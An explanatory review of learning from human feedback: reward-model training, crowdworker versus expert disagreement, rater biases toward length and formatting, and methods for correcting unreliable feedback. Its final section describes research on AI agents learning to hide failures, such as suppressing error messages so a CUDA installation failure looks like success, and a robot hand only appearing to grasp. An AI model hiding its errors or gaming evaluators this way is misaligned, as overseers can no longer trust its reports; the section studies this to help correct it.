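The same method can train a language model. Written answers are easier to compare than clips in one way, because both answers respond to the same text, whereas two clips usually started from different positions. The formula stays the same, but the reward model gives one score to a whole answer instead of scoring each step.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used learning from comparisons to train models to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit. They kept only forums that the general public could understand, so that evaluators could check each summary against the post. The full dataset contained 64,832 comparisons and took thousands of hours of work. People preferred the summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, to the original human-written ones 61%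 of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

Stiennon and colleagues didn't collect feedback continuously. They sent out large batches of comparisons, retrained, and sent out more. This made quality easier to control, but the policy trained for longer on a reward model that nobody was updating, which is how the endless *Pong* rallies had come about. They reduced the risk by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

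R = r − β ln(p_new / p_old)

Here r is the reward model's score for a summary, p_new is the probability that the policy now writes that summary, and p_old is the probability that it would have written it before reinforcement learning. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy has become 100 times as likely to write a summary, the penalty for that summary is 4.6β points. The penalty keeps the policy's summaries close to the kind of text that the reward model was trained to score.

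The method failed when this penalty was too weak. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies with weaker and weaker penalties and asked people to judge the summaries. The summaries improved at first and then got worse, even though the reward model kept predicting that people would like them more. At the weakest penalties, people were less likely to prefer summaries with higher predicted scores.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, moved from one task to almost any request a customer might make. They started with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked between four and nine answers to each request. Ranking saves reading time because ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, and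 ranking nine gives 36.

People preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, people preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. Training the largest InstructGPT with human feedback took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

The evaluators must have been much less certain of the answers than the Atari contractors were. Any two of them agreed only about 73% of the time. To save money, the researchers usually had only one contractor judge each comparison, so there was no majority vote to cancel out random errors. They also generally told contractors to skip anything they lacked the expertise to judge, so we can learn little from InstructGPT's success about feedback from people who don't know the subject.

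### What had changed by 2025 and 2026

In robotics, the basic method has changed very little. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* still uses the Bradley–Terry formula to learn from pairs of clips, though people now also give a reason for each choice, and both clips in a pair start from the same place. PEBBLE is still a standard point of comparison. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) tested a newer method against it, again with simulated feedback. It also noted that a person has to watch two clips to make one comparison but only one to give a rating.

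Researchers also still want to use less feedback. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) calls collecting comparisons "a critical bottleneck", and *UBP2* (2026) still treats learning from few comparisons as a challenge. This seems to conflict with the 2017 conclusion that reducing feedback further would save little, but that estimate was for simulated games, where the only large expenses were cheap labour and a rented computer.

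Two 2026 papers add slightly more evidence from real people. *OPRIDE* had 15 people with gaming experience make 50 comparisons each per Atari game. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* compared human labels with computer-generated ones on seven simulated robot tasks, averaging five runs of each. The average score was 75.5 with human labels and 78.6 with computer-generated ones. On four of the tasks, such as opening a door or a drawer, four people with no background in robotics provided the labels, and the scores were almost the same as with computer-generated labels. Most of the gap came from two walking tasks, for which the researchers had reused human labels from an earlier study. Four people is a very small group, but the result supports the 2017 finding that lay people can teach a robot when they can see whether it has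 succeeded.

*RubricHub* (2026) describes human preferences as the main basis of early methods for aligning language models. One of these methods, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Developers now also use rewards that a computer can check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a mathematical answer is correct. These rewards don't depend on anyone's opinion, but they work only where there is a clear right answer.

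For other tasks, many researchers now use rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a good answer should meet. A second language model can check each criterion and combine the results into a reward, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains. The reward depends heavily on how well that second model judges. In other systems, an AI model makes the comparisons instead of people. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) presents this as a way to address the shortage of human labels.

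Some of these newer systems still use comparisons. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that reward models based on preferences can be hard to interpret but apply to almost any task, including those with no answer that a computer can check. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained one model to write rubrics and another to apply them, and rewarded both for predicting which of two answers was preferred.

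## How far do the judgements of ordinary people differ from those of experts?

The most direct way to compare the two groups is to have them judge the same answers. Miranda and colleagues did this in MultiPref, a dataset released in 2024 with 10,461 pairs of answers from six language models. Two ordinary crowdworkers and two experts rated each pair on a five-point scale, from a clear preference for one answer to a clear preference for the other, with a tie in the middle.

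The "experts" in the MultiPref dataset are better-qualified crowdworkers. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that all 189 raters came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid online tasks, and that the dataset's creators classed raters as experts based on education, such as a bachelor's or graduate degree. The gap between the public and leading specialists could be larger than the gap between these two groups of crowdworkers.

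### The measured gap

In *Whose Gold?*, a preprint by a single independent researcher, Jha (2026) measured how often crowdworkers and experts disagreed about which of two answers was better. Each group had only two raters, who often disagreed with each other. To avoid needing a rule for settling those splits, Jha looked only at the 2,885 pairs of answers (27.6% of the dataset) where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts agreed with each other. The two groups gave different labels to 23.6% of these pairs. Usually one group preferred an answer and the other called a tie, but on 9.2% of these pairs, or about 265, the groups preferred opposite answers.

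Jha treats 9.2% as a minimum, because pairs on which raters agree are probably the easier ones. The figure for the whole dataset depends on how one counts splits between raters. If every split counts as a tie, opposite winners make up 2.5% of the dataset, because only the same 265 or so pairs can qualify. If a split counts as a win for the first answer when either rater chose it, and for the second otherwise, the figure is 29.8%.

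### How much of the gap comes from expertise?

When two experts rated the same pair, they disagreed 50.1% of the time, so an expert's label is not necessarily correct. This disagreement also means the groups would sometimes have disagreed even if they had been equally skilled.

Suppose every rater in both groups picks the better answer two-thirds of the time, and otherwise is equally likely to pick the worse answer or call a tie. Two raters from the same group would then disagree half the time, as the experts did. Both groups would be unanimous on 25% of the pairs. On those pairs, the two groups' labels would differ about 20% of the time, and the groups would pick opposite winners about 10% of the time.

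These figures are close to Jha's, although the two imaginary groups are identical. Real pairs of answers vary in difficulty, which would usually lower the figures, so the example doesn't prove that MultiPref's crowdworkers judged as well as its experts. But random error could explain much of the gap. Measuring how much would require comparing two experts with two other experts on the same answers, but MultiPref has only two experts per pair.

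Jha also looked at MT-Bench, a set of test conversations for chatbots. Its creators and a group of recruited experts had rated some of the same answers. On the 246 items where neither group was split, their labels differed 30.5% of the time and they picked opposite winners 8.5% of the time. The two groups disagreed about as much as MultiPref's experts and crowdworkers did, even though neither MT-Bench group consisted of ordinary crowdworkers.

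Practising lawyers also make many individual judgements that look like mistakes. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, varied a language model's instructions to produce legal work at three levels of quality. Lawyers who compared two versions picked the one meant to be better 66.9% of the time, when guessing would have scored 50%. Combining the lawyers' choices usually gave an order close to the intended one, with an average rank correlation of 0.908, where 1 is a perfect match. This suggests that many of the mistakes were random. Some may not have been mistakes, since the version meant to be better may not always have been better.

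### Why the ranking didn't change

Jha ranked MultiPref's six models by how often each won its comparisons, and got the same ranking from the crowdworkers' labels as from the experts'.

Experts and crowdworkers can disagree on many individual comparisons and still give a model a similar win rate, because their disagreements can cancel out. Suppose crowdworkers judge that a model won 600 of its 1,000 comparisons. Experts reverse 92 of those results, turning 48 wins into losses and 44 losses into wins. They have changed more than 9% of the results, but the model's win rate has only fallen from 60% to 59.6%.

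In MultiPref, switching between the judgements of ordinary people and those of experts changed the models' win rates by up to 2.8 points. The gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. The ranking stayed the same partly by luck, since Jha estimated that the two models 0.8 points apart had a 38% chance of swapping places.

Public rankings often contain dozens of models, so the gaps between neighbours are smaller. Jha estimated that switching groups would change at least one model's position with probability 0.86 if there were ten models and 0.9997 if there were twenty. These estimates assume that the models are evenly spaced over the same range of win rates as the original six, and that each model's win rate shifts independently, following a bell curve whose width Jha measured from only those six. Swaps are more likely if models bunch together,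 as they often do in real rankings. But a change of position may just mean that two nearly equal models trade places.

Jha checked this method by repeatedly resampling the real data, and got almost the same chance of a change in the ranking as the method gives for six evenly spaced models, which is 28%. The match is probably a coincidence, because the real models weren't evenly spaced, and the same calculation with their actual gaps gives about 60%. The 28% also conflicts with the 38% chance of a swap for a single pair, because the chance of any change in the ranking can't be lower than the chance of one particular change. The 0.86 is best read as a rough illustration of how quickly a ranking becomes fragile as the gaps shrink.

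### Why single labels matter in training

A reward model learns from individual comparisons, so disagreements between crowdworkers and experts may affect it even if they cancel out in a ranking of models. Suppose that, on medical questions, crowdworkers tend to prefer confident but wrong answers, while experts prefer correct ones. A model could gain wins on medical questions when crowdworkers replace experts, and lose the same number on questions about cooking. Its overall win rate would stay the same, but a reward model trained on the crowdworkers' labels could still learn to favour confident medical errors.

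Random disagreements do less harm than systematic ones, because contradictory labels on similar pairs have opposite effects on the reward model and so mostly waste data. Jha expects reward models to reproduce the differences between groups, but didn't train any to test this.

When Jha tested AI judges, two Qwen language models and one of Google's Gemma models agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts. The gaps were 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points on the pairs for which a judge gave the same verdict whichever answer came first. Across all pairs, the gaps were 2.2 to 4.3 points, and two of the three were no longer clearly different from zero. Jha doesn't know the cause, but one untested possibility is that developers had trained these models on crowdworkers' preferences. Developers who report that an AI judge agrees with people should also report who those people were.

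### Confident answers hide errors

A well-known earlier study found a much larger gap on one specific task, spotting factual errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models summarise news, describe products and answer how-to questions. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound cautious or assertive, and asked crowdworkers to mark errors in the answers. The researchers then checked a sample themselves. Leaving out answers in which the model refused to help, the two groups found factual errors in these shares of the answers:

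| Tone of the answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, where the crowdworkers found the fewest. The researchers are an imperfect standard, since there were only three of them and they knew what they were testing. But the crowdworkers' mistakes were mostly in the same direction, so adding more crowdworkers would not have fixed them.

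Low pay may explain these errors better than lack of knowledge does. Crowdworkers had instructions to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia, so they could have caught many of the errors. But they earned 60 pence for checking two answers for several kinds of error, so they had little reason to spend long on each claim. Better pay and more time might have closed some of the gap, even with the same workers.

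Hosking and colleagues also asked a separate group of crowdworkers to score the answers overall. Refusing to answer lowered the score the most, while factual errors lowered it much less. More assertive answers tended to get higher scores, with a correlation of 0.68, but this may be because good answers sound more assertive.

### Length and formatting

Hosking and colleagues found that people preferred longer answers up to the point where they became repetitive. Later studies found a similar preference for length. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), 106 people in the US, recruited through Prolific, rated answers either as text or as audio. They rated longer answers higher in both forms, but the effect was stronger in text.

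*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers to clinical cases were systematically longer, and that preference was negatively associated with the qualities that matter most for safety. A longer answer may be better because it is more complete, but in medicine, at least, it is not always safer.

Public voting sites provide far more data. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor writes a request and gets answers from two unnamed models. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains, the site reveals the models' names only after the visitor votes, so people can't choose an answer because of its brand. Visitors can still prefer an answer because of its style.

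Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 127,000 votes on Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. They estimated how strongly each of several features was associated with winning, after accounting for the other features and for which models wrote the answers. Between two otherwise evenly matched answers, one with a typical amount more bold text would win about 52.6% of the time. The figure was about 52% for a longer answer and 54% for one with a more varied vocabulary.

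These effects are small for any one vote, but they add up when the same features appear in all of a model's answers. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted the ranking for all the features together, 36 of the 116 models moved at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which formats its answers heavily, fell 48 places.

The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily better, since comparisons with other benchmarks gave no sign that it measured ability more accurately than the original. Bold text could help readers find the important part of an answer, and a model that explains things fully will write more. Zilinskas and colleagues had no expert ratings of the same answers, so the votes show which answers win on the site but not whether experts would have voted differently.

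### What people read before they choose

Raters may rely on length and formatting partly because they can see both without reading the whole answer. To find out what people read, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (*Tracing How Annotators Think*, 2025) blurred the text of 1,000 pairs of answers. Three hundred people from Prolific had to move the mouse over the words to reveal them.

The participants often skipped the ends of answers, especially of the answer they rejected. On average they skipped about 22 words of the rejected answer and 16 of the chosen one. They most often went back to check something in the answer they chose. People who read this way could easily miss a serious error in the last paragraph, or a correction that would have changed their judgement of the rejected answer.

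Skipping text didn't make people disagree more, however. Pairs of raters who agreed had read about as much as pairs who didn't. People may stop reading once one answer is clearly worse. Or they may agree because they all read the same opening and miss the same things later. De Langis and colleagues didn't check the answers for errors, so their data can't show which explanation is right. The blurred text also slowed people down, which may have made them skip more than usual.

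### Telling taste from error

Two people can disagree without either being wrong. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement between raters, separates preferences from errors, and random variation from systematic variation. A systematic difference between two groups may therefore be a difference in taste, as it would be if crowdworkers consistently liked shorter answers than experts did.

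Zhang and colleagues examined why MultiPref's raters disagreed. They selected the pairs on which raters preferred different answers and at least one rater had more than a slight preference, which was about 39% of the dataset. Three of the researchers then labelled the causes of disagreement in a sample of 50 pairs, sometimes giving a pair more than one. They found differences over how much detail to give in 38% of the sample, differences over format in 20%, and requests that could be read in more than one way in 20%. Errors in the answers played a part in only 14%, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2, a dataset rated by about 1,000 US crowdworkers.

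From this, most disagreement looks like a matter of taste, but the result doesn't measure how often raters are wrong. If all four raters miss the same error, they don't disagree, and the pair never enters the sample. Hosking and colleagues found mistakes of this kind by checking the answers themselves.

Reward models generally don't distinguish differences in raters' taste from raters' errors. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models scored one answer above the other by about as much when raters were divided as when they agreed. If half the raters want a 50-word answer and half want 350 words, such a model may treat one length as simply better.

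In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts agreed closely on the quality of emotional support, even though it can seem a matter of taste. Their ratings of how well replies met a standard called Soothe had an agreement score of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Pairs of lay raters scored only 0.27 on a related measure. The experts seem to have applied a shared standard that the lay raters lacked, though the experts may also have learned the same conventions. Averaging the lay ratings brought them closer to the experts', with a score of 0.53, so some of the differences between lay raters were random and cancelled out.

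On another standard, called Endorse, agreement among the experts themselves was only 0.40, so there was less of an expert consensus for lay people to match. The average lay rating agreed with the average expert rating about as well, at 0.41.

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) gives a clearer example of lay people missing something. In 48% of the conversations where experts judged a reply dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought it validated the other person's feelings or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. Because one crowdworker is enough for a conversation to count, the figure would rise with more crowdworkers, but some of them apparently didn't notice that a polite reply was dismissive.

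### When ordinary users are the right judges

Users are the best judges of what they wanted. If someone asks for a short answer in plain language, no expert can overrule them on whether the answer was too long or too hard to follow. In one MultiPref request, a person had overheard the term "Schrödinger's cat" and wanted it explained. A physicist can tell whether the explanation is right, but the person who asked is a better judge of whether it made sense to them.

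Users are the authority on what they want from an answer, but crowdworkers usually judge answers to other people's questions. They have to guess how much the person asking knew and how much detail that person wanted. Visitors to Chatbot Arena and Compar:IA judge answers to their own requests, so their votes are better evidence of what users want, though not better evidence of what is true.

Users have no such authority on whether a drug dose is safe, a contract clause is enforceable or a historical date is correct, because the answers don't depend on their opinions or preferences.

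Many comparisons mix the two kinds of question. Someone may choose a longer answer because they enjoy the detail, or because they assume that a longer answer is more accurate. One way to tell is to ask whether they would change their mind if they learned that the extra paragraphs were wrong. If they would, they were using length as a guide to accuracy, and an expert could have corrected them. The usual comparison records only the vote for the longer answer, so the reward model gets the same label in both cases.

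## How can a learning system allow for unreliable feedback?

A majority vote reduces random errors but makes shared ones worse. Suppose five evaluators independently choose between two answers. If each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time, but if each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 32% of the time.

A developer who knew that these evaluators were wrong more often than right could reverse every verdict and be right more often than wrong. So even poor feedback can be useful to someone who knows how it goes wrong. Every method of correcting feedback relies on some knowledge of its errors, and can mislead when that knowledge is wrong.

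### Finding the reliable evaluators without an answer key

A majority vote treats all evaluators alike. If one evaluator is right 95% of the time and four others are right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 80% of the time, and the developer would do better to listen only to the best evaluator. The developer could look for that person by testing everyone on questions with known answers, but sometimes nobody has the answers.

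In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) estimated how often observers make mistakes in patient records when nobody knows the patient's true response. Their method starts with a guess at each right answer, such as the majority's choice. It scores each observer against those guesses, then uses the scores to make better guesses, giving more weight to the observers who scored well. It repeats these two steps until the results stop changing, a procedure Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure".

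Marking people against guesses based on their own answers works, though it may seem circular, because how often people agree depends on how accurate they are. Suppose Ann is right 90% of the time, Bob 80% and Carl 60%, on questions with two possible answers. If their mistakes are independent, Ann and Bob agree 74% of the time (both are right 72% of the time and both wrong 2%), Ann and Carl 58%, and Bob and Carl 56%. Someone who saw only these three rates of agreement could calculate how accurate each person is.

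They could also infer accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40% from the same data, because three people who are usually wrong agree just as often as three people who are usually right. Choosing between the two sets of figures requires assuming that most evaluators do better than chance, and that assumption fails when evaluators share a misconception.

The independence assumption is just as important. Once we know the right answer to a question, one evaluator's mistake must not make another's more likely. Suppose Bob and Carl both copy their answers from the same chatbot, which is right 60% of the time. They then agree with each other on every question, and each agrees with Ann 58% of the time. Because the method assumes that their mistakes are independent, it would estimate that Bob and Carl are never wrong and that Ann is right 58% of the time. It would therefore give full weight to the chatbot's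 answers and almost none to Ann's, even though she is the best evaluator. Less extreme cases cause smaller errors of the same kind. For example, mistakes tend to bunch together even when nobody copies, because some questions are harder than others for everybody.

The method also needs several people to answer the same questions. InstructGPT's developers usually paid only one contractor to judge each comparison, which left little overlap. When the evaluators are users of a product, there may be no overlap, because each user asks the system a different question.

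### Judging users by which model they pick

ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. The user knows what they wanted, but may click either answer just to get on with their work. OpenAI can't plant test questions with known answers, because users decide what to ask.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, proposed getting the two answers from different models, one stronger than the other. A user who reads both answers should pick the stronger model's answer more often, while a user who clicks at random will pick it half the time. They described this with a formula:

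P(user picks the stronger model's answer) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

Here μ is the probability that an attentive person would prefer the stronger model's answer, averaged over the questions that users ask. The user's attentiveness, η, runs from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. If μ is 0.8 and someone picks the stronger model's answer 65% of the time, their attentiveness is (0.65 − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.5), or 0.5. The 10% error allowance that Christiano and colleagues used amounts to setting attentiveness at 0.9 for everyone. Cai and Li instead estimate it for each user, with a back-and-forth procedure like Dawid and Skene's. The calculation uses only the user's record of choices, not the text of the questions or answers.

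Both numbers can't be worked out from the choices alone, however. Someone who picks the stronger model's answer 60% of the time might be fully attentive when μ is 0.6, or mostly careless, with an attentiveness of 0.2, when μ is 1. Cai and Li assumed that μ was known and the same for every user, and suggested that a company could estimate it by having engineers or language experts label a few tens of examples. But users ask about different things, so μ may differ between them. If it is assumed to be the same, someone who asks only easy questions, which both models answer well, would look careless. Cai and Li suggested grouping similar users or taking their questions into account.

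They tested the method on 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each. When a simulated user was paying attention, it chose whichever answer a reward model scored higher. Otherwise it chose at random. Cai and Li then trained a language model on the choices of all the users, or of only the 80% who seemed most attentive. They measured how often the trained model's answers beat those of the same model before training:

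| Source of the questions | Mix of users | Trained on all users | Trained on the most attentive 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Two types, careless and attentive | 63% | 67% |
| UltraFeedback | A continuous range | 58% | 64% |
| HelpSteer3 | Two types, careless and attentive | 67% | 73% |
| HelpSteer3 | A continuous range | 67% | 68% |

The gains ranged from 1 to 6 percentage points, even though the filtered training sets were a fifth smaller. But one of the two models that wrote the answers was much stronger, with about 14 times as many parameters as the other. On the UltraFeedback questions, its answer was better 98% of the time, according to the reward model. A developer could have produced almost perfect labels for these questions by ignoring the users and always marking the stronger model as the winner.

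A fairer test used two models of similar size, with μ at 0.74. Filtering raised the win rate from 60% to 64%, compared with 67% when Cai and Li selected users by their true attentiveness. When both answers came from the same model, μ was 0.5 and filtering had no effect, because attentive and careless users both picked each side half the time. A large gap between the models makes careless users easy to spot, but it also means that users' choices add little.

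The simulated users behaved exactly as the formula assumes, so the experiment can't show whether real users do. A real person may read a short answer carefully and skim a long one, whereas the formula gives each user one level of attentiveness for everything.

The method also screens only for carelessness. If the stronger model writes longer answers, someone who always picks the longer answer without reading either will look attentive. A doctor who notices that the stronger model has made a fluent mistake, and picks the weaker model's answer, will look less attentive than a patient who doesn't notice. When every user has made the same number of choices, keeping the users who look most attentive means keeping those who most often picked the stronger model's answers. This could remove some of the people who know the most about the subject.

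### Learning from what a specialist can rule out

Some evaluators are attentive but have expertise in only part of the question. A cardiologist may be confident that heart disease isn't causing a patient's symptoms but not know what is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) presents a way to measure a model's accuracy from such partial answers.

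One method applies to multiple-choice questions where each option belongs to a different specialist's field. For each question, the developer picks one of the specialists at random and asks whether the option from their field is correct. If the specialist says yes, the developer has the right answer, but a no rules out only that option.

This is enough to estimate how often the model is right. Suppose there are K options and the model's accuracy is A. When the model is right, it never picks the option that the specialist ruled out. When it is wrong, which happens at a rate of 1 − A, it has picked one of the K − 1 wrong options. The specialist was chosen at random, so each wrong option had an equal chance of being the one ruled out. The model's wrong answer therefore matches it one time in K − 1. If r is the rate at which the model picks the ruled-out option, then

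r = (1 − A) / (K − 1), and so A = 1 − (K − 1)r.

With four options, a model that picks the ruled-out option 10% of the time has an accuracy of 1 − 3 × 0.10, or 70%. This holds even if the model picks some wrong answers more often than others, as long as the wrong option to rule out is chosen at random.

However, multiplying r by K − 1 also multiplies its random error. With sixteen options, for example, one extra match per hundred questions lowers the estimated accuracy by 15 points. To get the same precision as with full answers, the developer needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many ruled-out options. That is about four times as many for a model with 70% accuracy on questions with four options, and 71 times as many for a model with 20% accuracy on questions with sixteen.

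Yin and colleagues tested the estimate on standard exams for language models. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, a small OpenAI model was 78.0% accurate according to the full answer key. Three samples of 300 ruled-out options gave an average estimate of 77.0%, but the individual estimates varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 12.5 points. Combining full answers with ruled-out options, and giving more weight to whichever was more precise, reduced the standard deviation to 1.6 points. The combined estimates came within a point of the full answer key in four of the five tests. On the fifth, a set of difficult science questions called GPQA, the estimate was 65.1%, compared with 59.5% from the full key. That test used smaller samples of 120 questions each, and an estimate from full answers alone was off by almost as much.

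Two other tests were closer to the situation the method is meant for. In one, a model had to match medical abstracts to categories of disease. Its estimated accuracy was 70.4% using full answers and 68.8% using ruled-out options. In the other, a model had to identify which of 16 industries a Japanese financial report came from. With the original 496 reports, the estimate was 19.4% using full answers and 10.8% using ruled-out options, with a typical error of about 16 points. After the researchers expanded the collection to 3,269 reports, the estimates were 21.7% and 26.6%.

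In all of these tests, the researchers generated the ruled-out options from the answer keys instead of asking cardiologists or industry analysts, so every "no" was correct and the random choice was perfectly even. The tests therefore check the mathematics, but not whether specialists can answer reliably.

Yin and colleagues also used ruled-out options to guide two existing programs that improve AI systems by trying different ways of organising calls to a language model and keeping those that score well. The programs found arrangements that beat several designed by hand on science, mathematics and medical questions. The researchers tried two scores, the corrected accuracy and the plain rate of avoiding ruled-out options, and reported whichever worked better. The results therefore look somewhat stronger than they would for a developer who had to choose one score in advance.

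### When ruled-out options mislead

The estimate can be far off if people choose which option to rule out. Most people would start with the silliest one. Suppose a model is 70% accurate on questions with four options, and it picks the silliest option only 2% of the time. The formula would then estimate its accuracy at 94%. If evaluators instead ruled out the most tempting wrong answer, and the model chose that answer every time it was wrong, the estimate would drop to 10%.

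Evaluators with no relevant specialty can often dismiss an absurd diagnosis, but a good model rarely picks absurd options. Asking these evaluators to eliminate whatever they can would therefore make a model look better than it is.

Mistakes by specialists cause the opposite error. If 5% of the ruled-out options are correct, a model with 70% accuracy will pick the ruled-out option about 13% of the time instead of 10%, and its estimated accuracy will fall to 61%. Yin and colleagues acknowledged that specialists may be biased or unsure, or work in overlapping fields, and pointed to existing methods that might handle these problems.

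The method also needs questions that divide neatly into fields. Yin and colleagues suggested that software debugging could fit, because the engineer responsible for each component can say whether the fault lies there. The method seems harder to apply to an essay, where there is no list of options and each expert might object to a different sentence.

### When a clean log hides a failure

Even a careful, well-informed evaluator may see only part of what happened. For example, a person who asks an AI agent to install software may read a log afterwards without seeing everything the agent did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses this situation to show how feedback can teach an agent to hide its mistakes.

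In one example, an agent has to install a graphics card driver and then CUDA, a package that lets programs use the card for calculations. The agent can add a short instruction to its command that discards any error messages. If the CUDA installation then fails, the log shows only that the driver was installed successfully, just as it would if the agent had never tried to install CUDA.

Suppose installing the driver and stopping is worth 1 point to the evaluator, a visible failure to install CUDA is worth −4, and a hidden failure is worth −5, because hiding an error makes the outcome worse. An evaluator who sees only the success message for the driver thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent hid a failure, so they value this log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2.

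| What happened after the driver was installed | True value | Evaluator's rating |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA failed and the log shows the error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed and the agent hid the error | −5 | −2 |
| The agent stopped without trying CUDA | 1 | −2 |

The evaluator rates the hidden failure 2 points above the visible one, although it is 1 point worse. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the evaluator would prefer the hidden failure in about 88% of comparisons. More evaluators wouldn't help, because they would all read the same log.

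The evaluator in this example is already quite suspicious. They would rate the hidden failure below the visible one only if they put the chance of a hidden failure above 83% whenever the log mentioned only the driver. If they considered a hidden failure no worse than a visible one, hiding the failure would earn a higher rating as long as they had any doubt that it had occurred.

The agent still has an incentive to hide errors if the installation sometimes succeeds. A successful installation of CUDA is worth 11 points and appears in the log whether or not the agent hides errors. If it succeeds half the time, an agent that shows its errors both averages and appears to earn 3.5 points, while one that hides them averages 3 points but appears to earn 4.5. Training on these ratings therefore favours hiding errors. Lang and colleagues call this "deceptive inflation", meaning that the agent gets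 better ratings by making people overestimate its results. The definition doesn't require the agent to intend to deceive.

A more suspicious evaluator can cause a different problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the agent should install the driver and stop, for 1 point. An evaluator who is 90% sure that such a log hides a failure would rate it at −4.4. The agent can get a better rating by attempting the installation with its errors visible, which is worth −2.5 on average. Lang and colleagues call this "overjustification", because the agent does harmful work just to show that it is hiding nothing. They proved that when evaluators see only part of what happened, and ordinary training on their feedback favours a worse policy over the best one, the result must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

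### Correcting for what the evaluator believed

The usual training method treats a rating of −2 as the value of what the agent did. Lang and colleagues instead treated it as the average value of everything the evaluator thought might have happened. If the learning system is given the probability the evaluator assigned to each possibility, it can look for a set of values that would explain all the ratings.

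Sometimes only one set of values fits, apart from a constant that doesn't affect which behaviour is best. In another of their examples, an agent installs the programming language Python and then tries to install NumPy, a package for numerical work. By default, a successful NumPy installation leaves no message in the log, so it looks the same as not trying. But the value of stopping after installing Python can be worked out from the evaluator's ratings of other, unambiguous logs. Suppose the evaluator rates the ambiguous log 2.5 points above that value and thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent installed NumPy. Installing NumPy must then be worth 5 points more than stopping.

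In the CUDA example, more than one set of values fits the evaluator's feedback. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors. If the evaluator considers the two cases equally likely and rates the log at 11, each may be worth 11, or one may be worth 21 and the other 1. If the learning system assigns 21 to success with errors hidden, it will teach the agent to hide errors. No amount of feedback on these logs would determine which values are correct.

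Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four versions of these two examples, using a simulated evaluator whose beliefs the learning system knew exactly. Ordinary training chose the wrong policy in all four, while the corrected training chose the best policy in three. In the fourth, a version of the CUDA example, the corrected training still taught the agent to hide errors. The researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the ratings in that case also fitted more than one set of values.

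Nobody can know a real person's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues proved that small errors in the assumed beliefs lead to small errors in the estimated values, but only when the ratings leave no ambiguity. The system would still need a good account of what the evaluator would believe after reading each possible log.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes evaluators' beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a robot has grasped an object. This is more realistic than assuming that people assign probabilities to every possible sequence of events. When OpenAI's robot hand only appeared to grasp its target, a learning system with a model of the evaluators' beliefs could have attributed their praise to the grasp they thought they saw.

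In one example, a child called Alice rates four stories that contain different amounts of rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Her ratings give four equations with four unknowns, one for each feature, and these have a single solution. She likes non-linear stories (2 points) and scary ones (1), but dislikes moral lessons (−1) and rule-breaking (−2). The system can then predict how much she would enjoy any other mix of these features.

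The same calculation can fail for computer code. Suppose an evaluator reviews several pieces of code and misses a security vulnerability in one of them. None of their ratings reflects what they think of vulnerabilities, so the ratings are consistent with the evaluator hating them, not caring about them or even liking them. Lang and Forré showed that adding one piece of code where the evaluator does notice a vulnerability can solve the problem. If the evaluator rates that code −6 and otherwise identical code 4, a vulnerability they notice lowers the rating by 10 points. The system can then subtract 10 from the rating of the code where they missed one.

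So evaluators don't have to catch every problem, but they have to catch each kind of problem at least sometimes. The learning system also has to identify the problems they missed and infer that they missed them. In the earlier example of a popular medical myth, people's ratings of other answers may well show that they dislike false medical claims. A system that had learned that the myth was false and that people believed it could then mark down answers that repeated it, even though people had preferred them.

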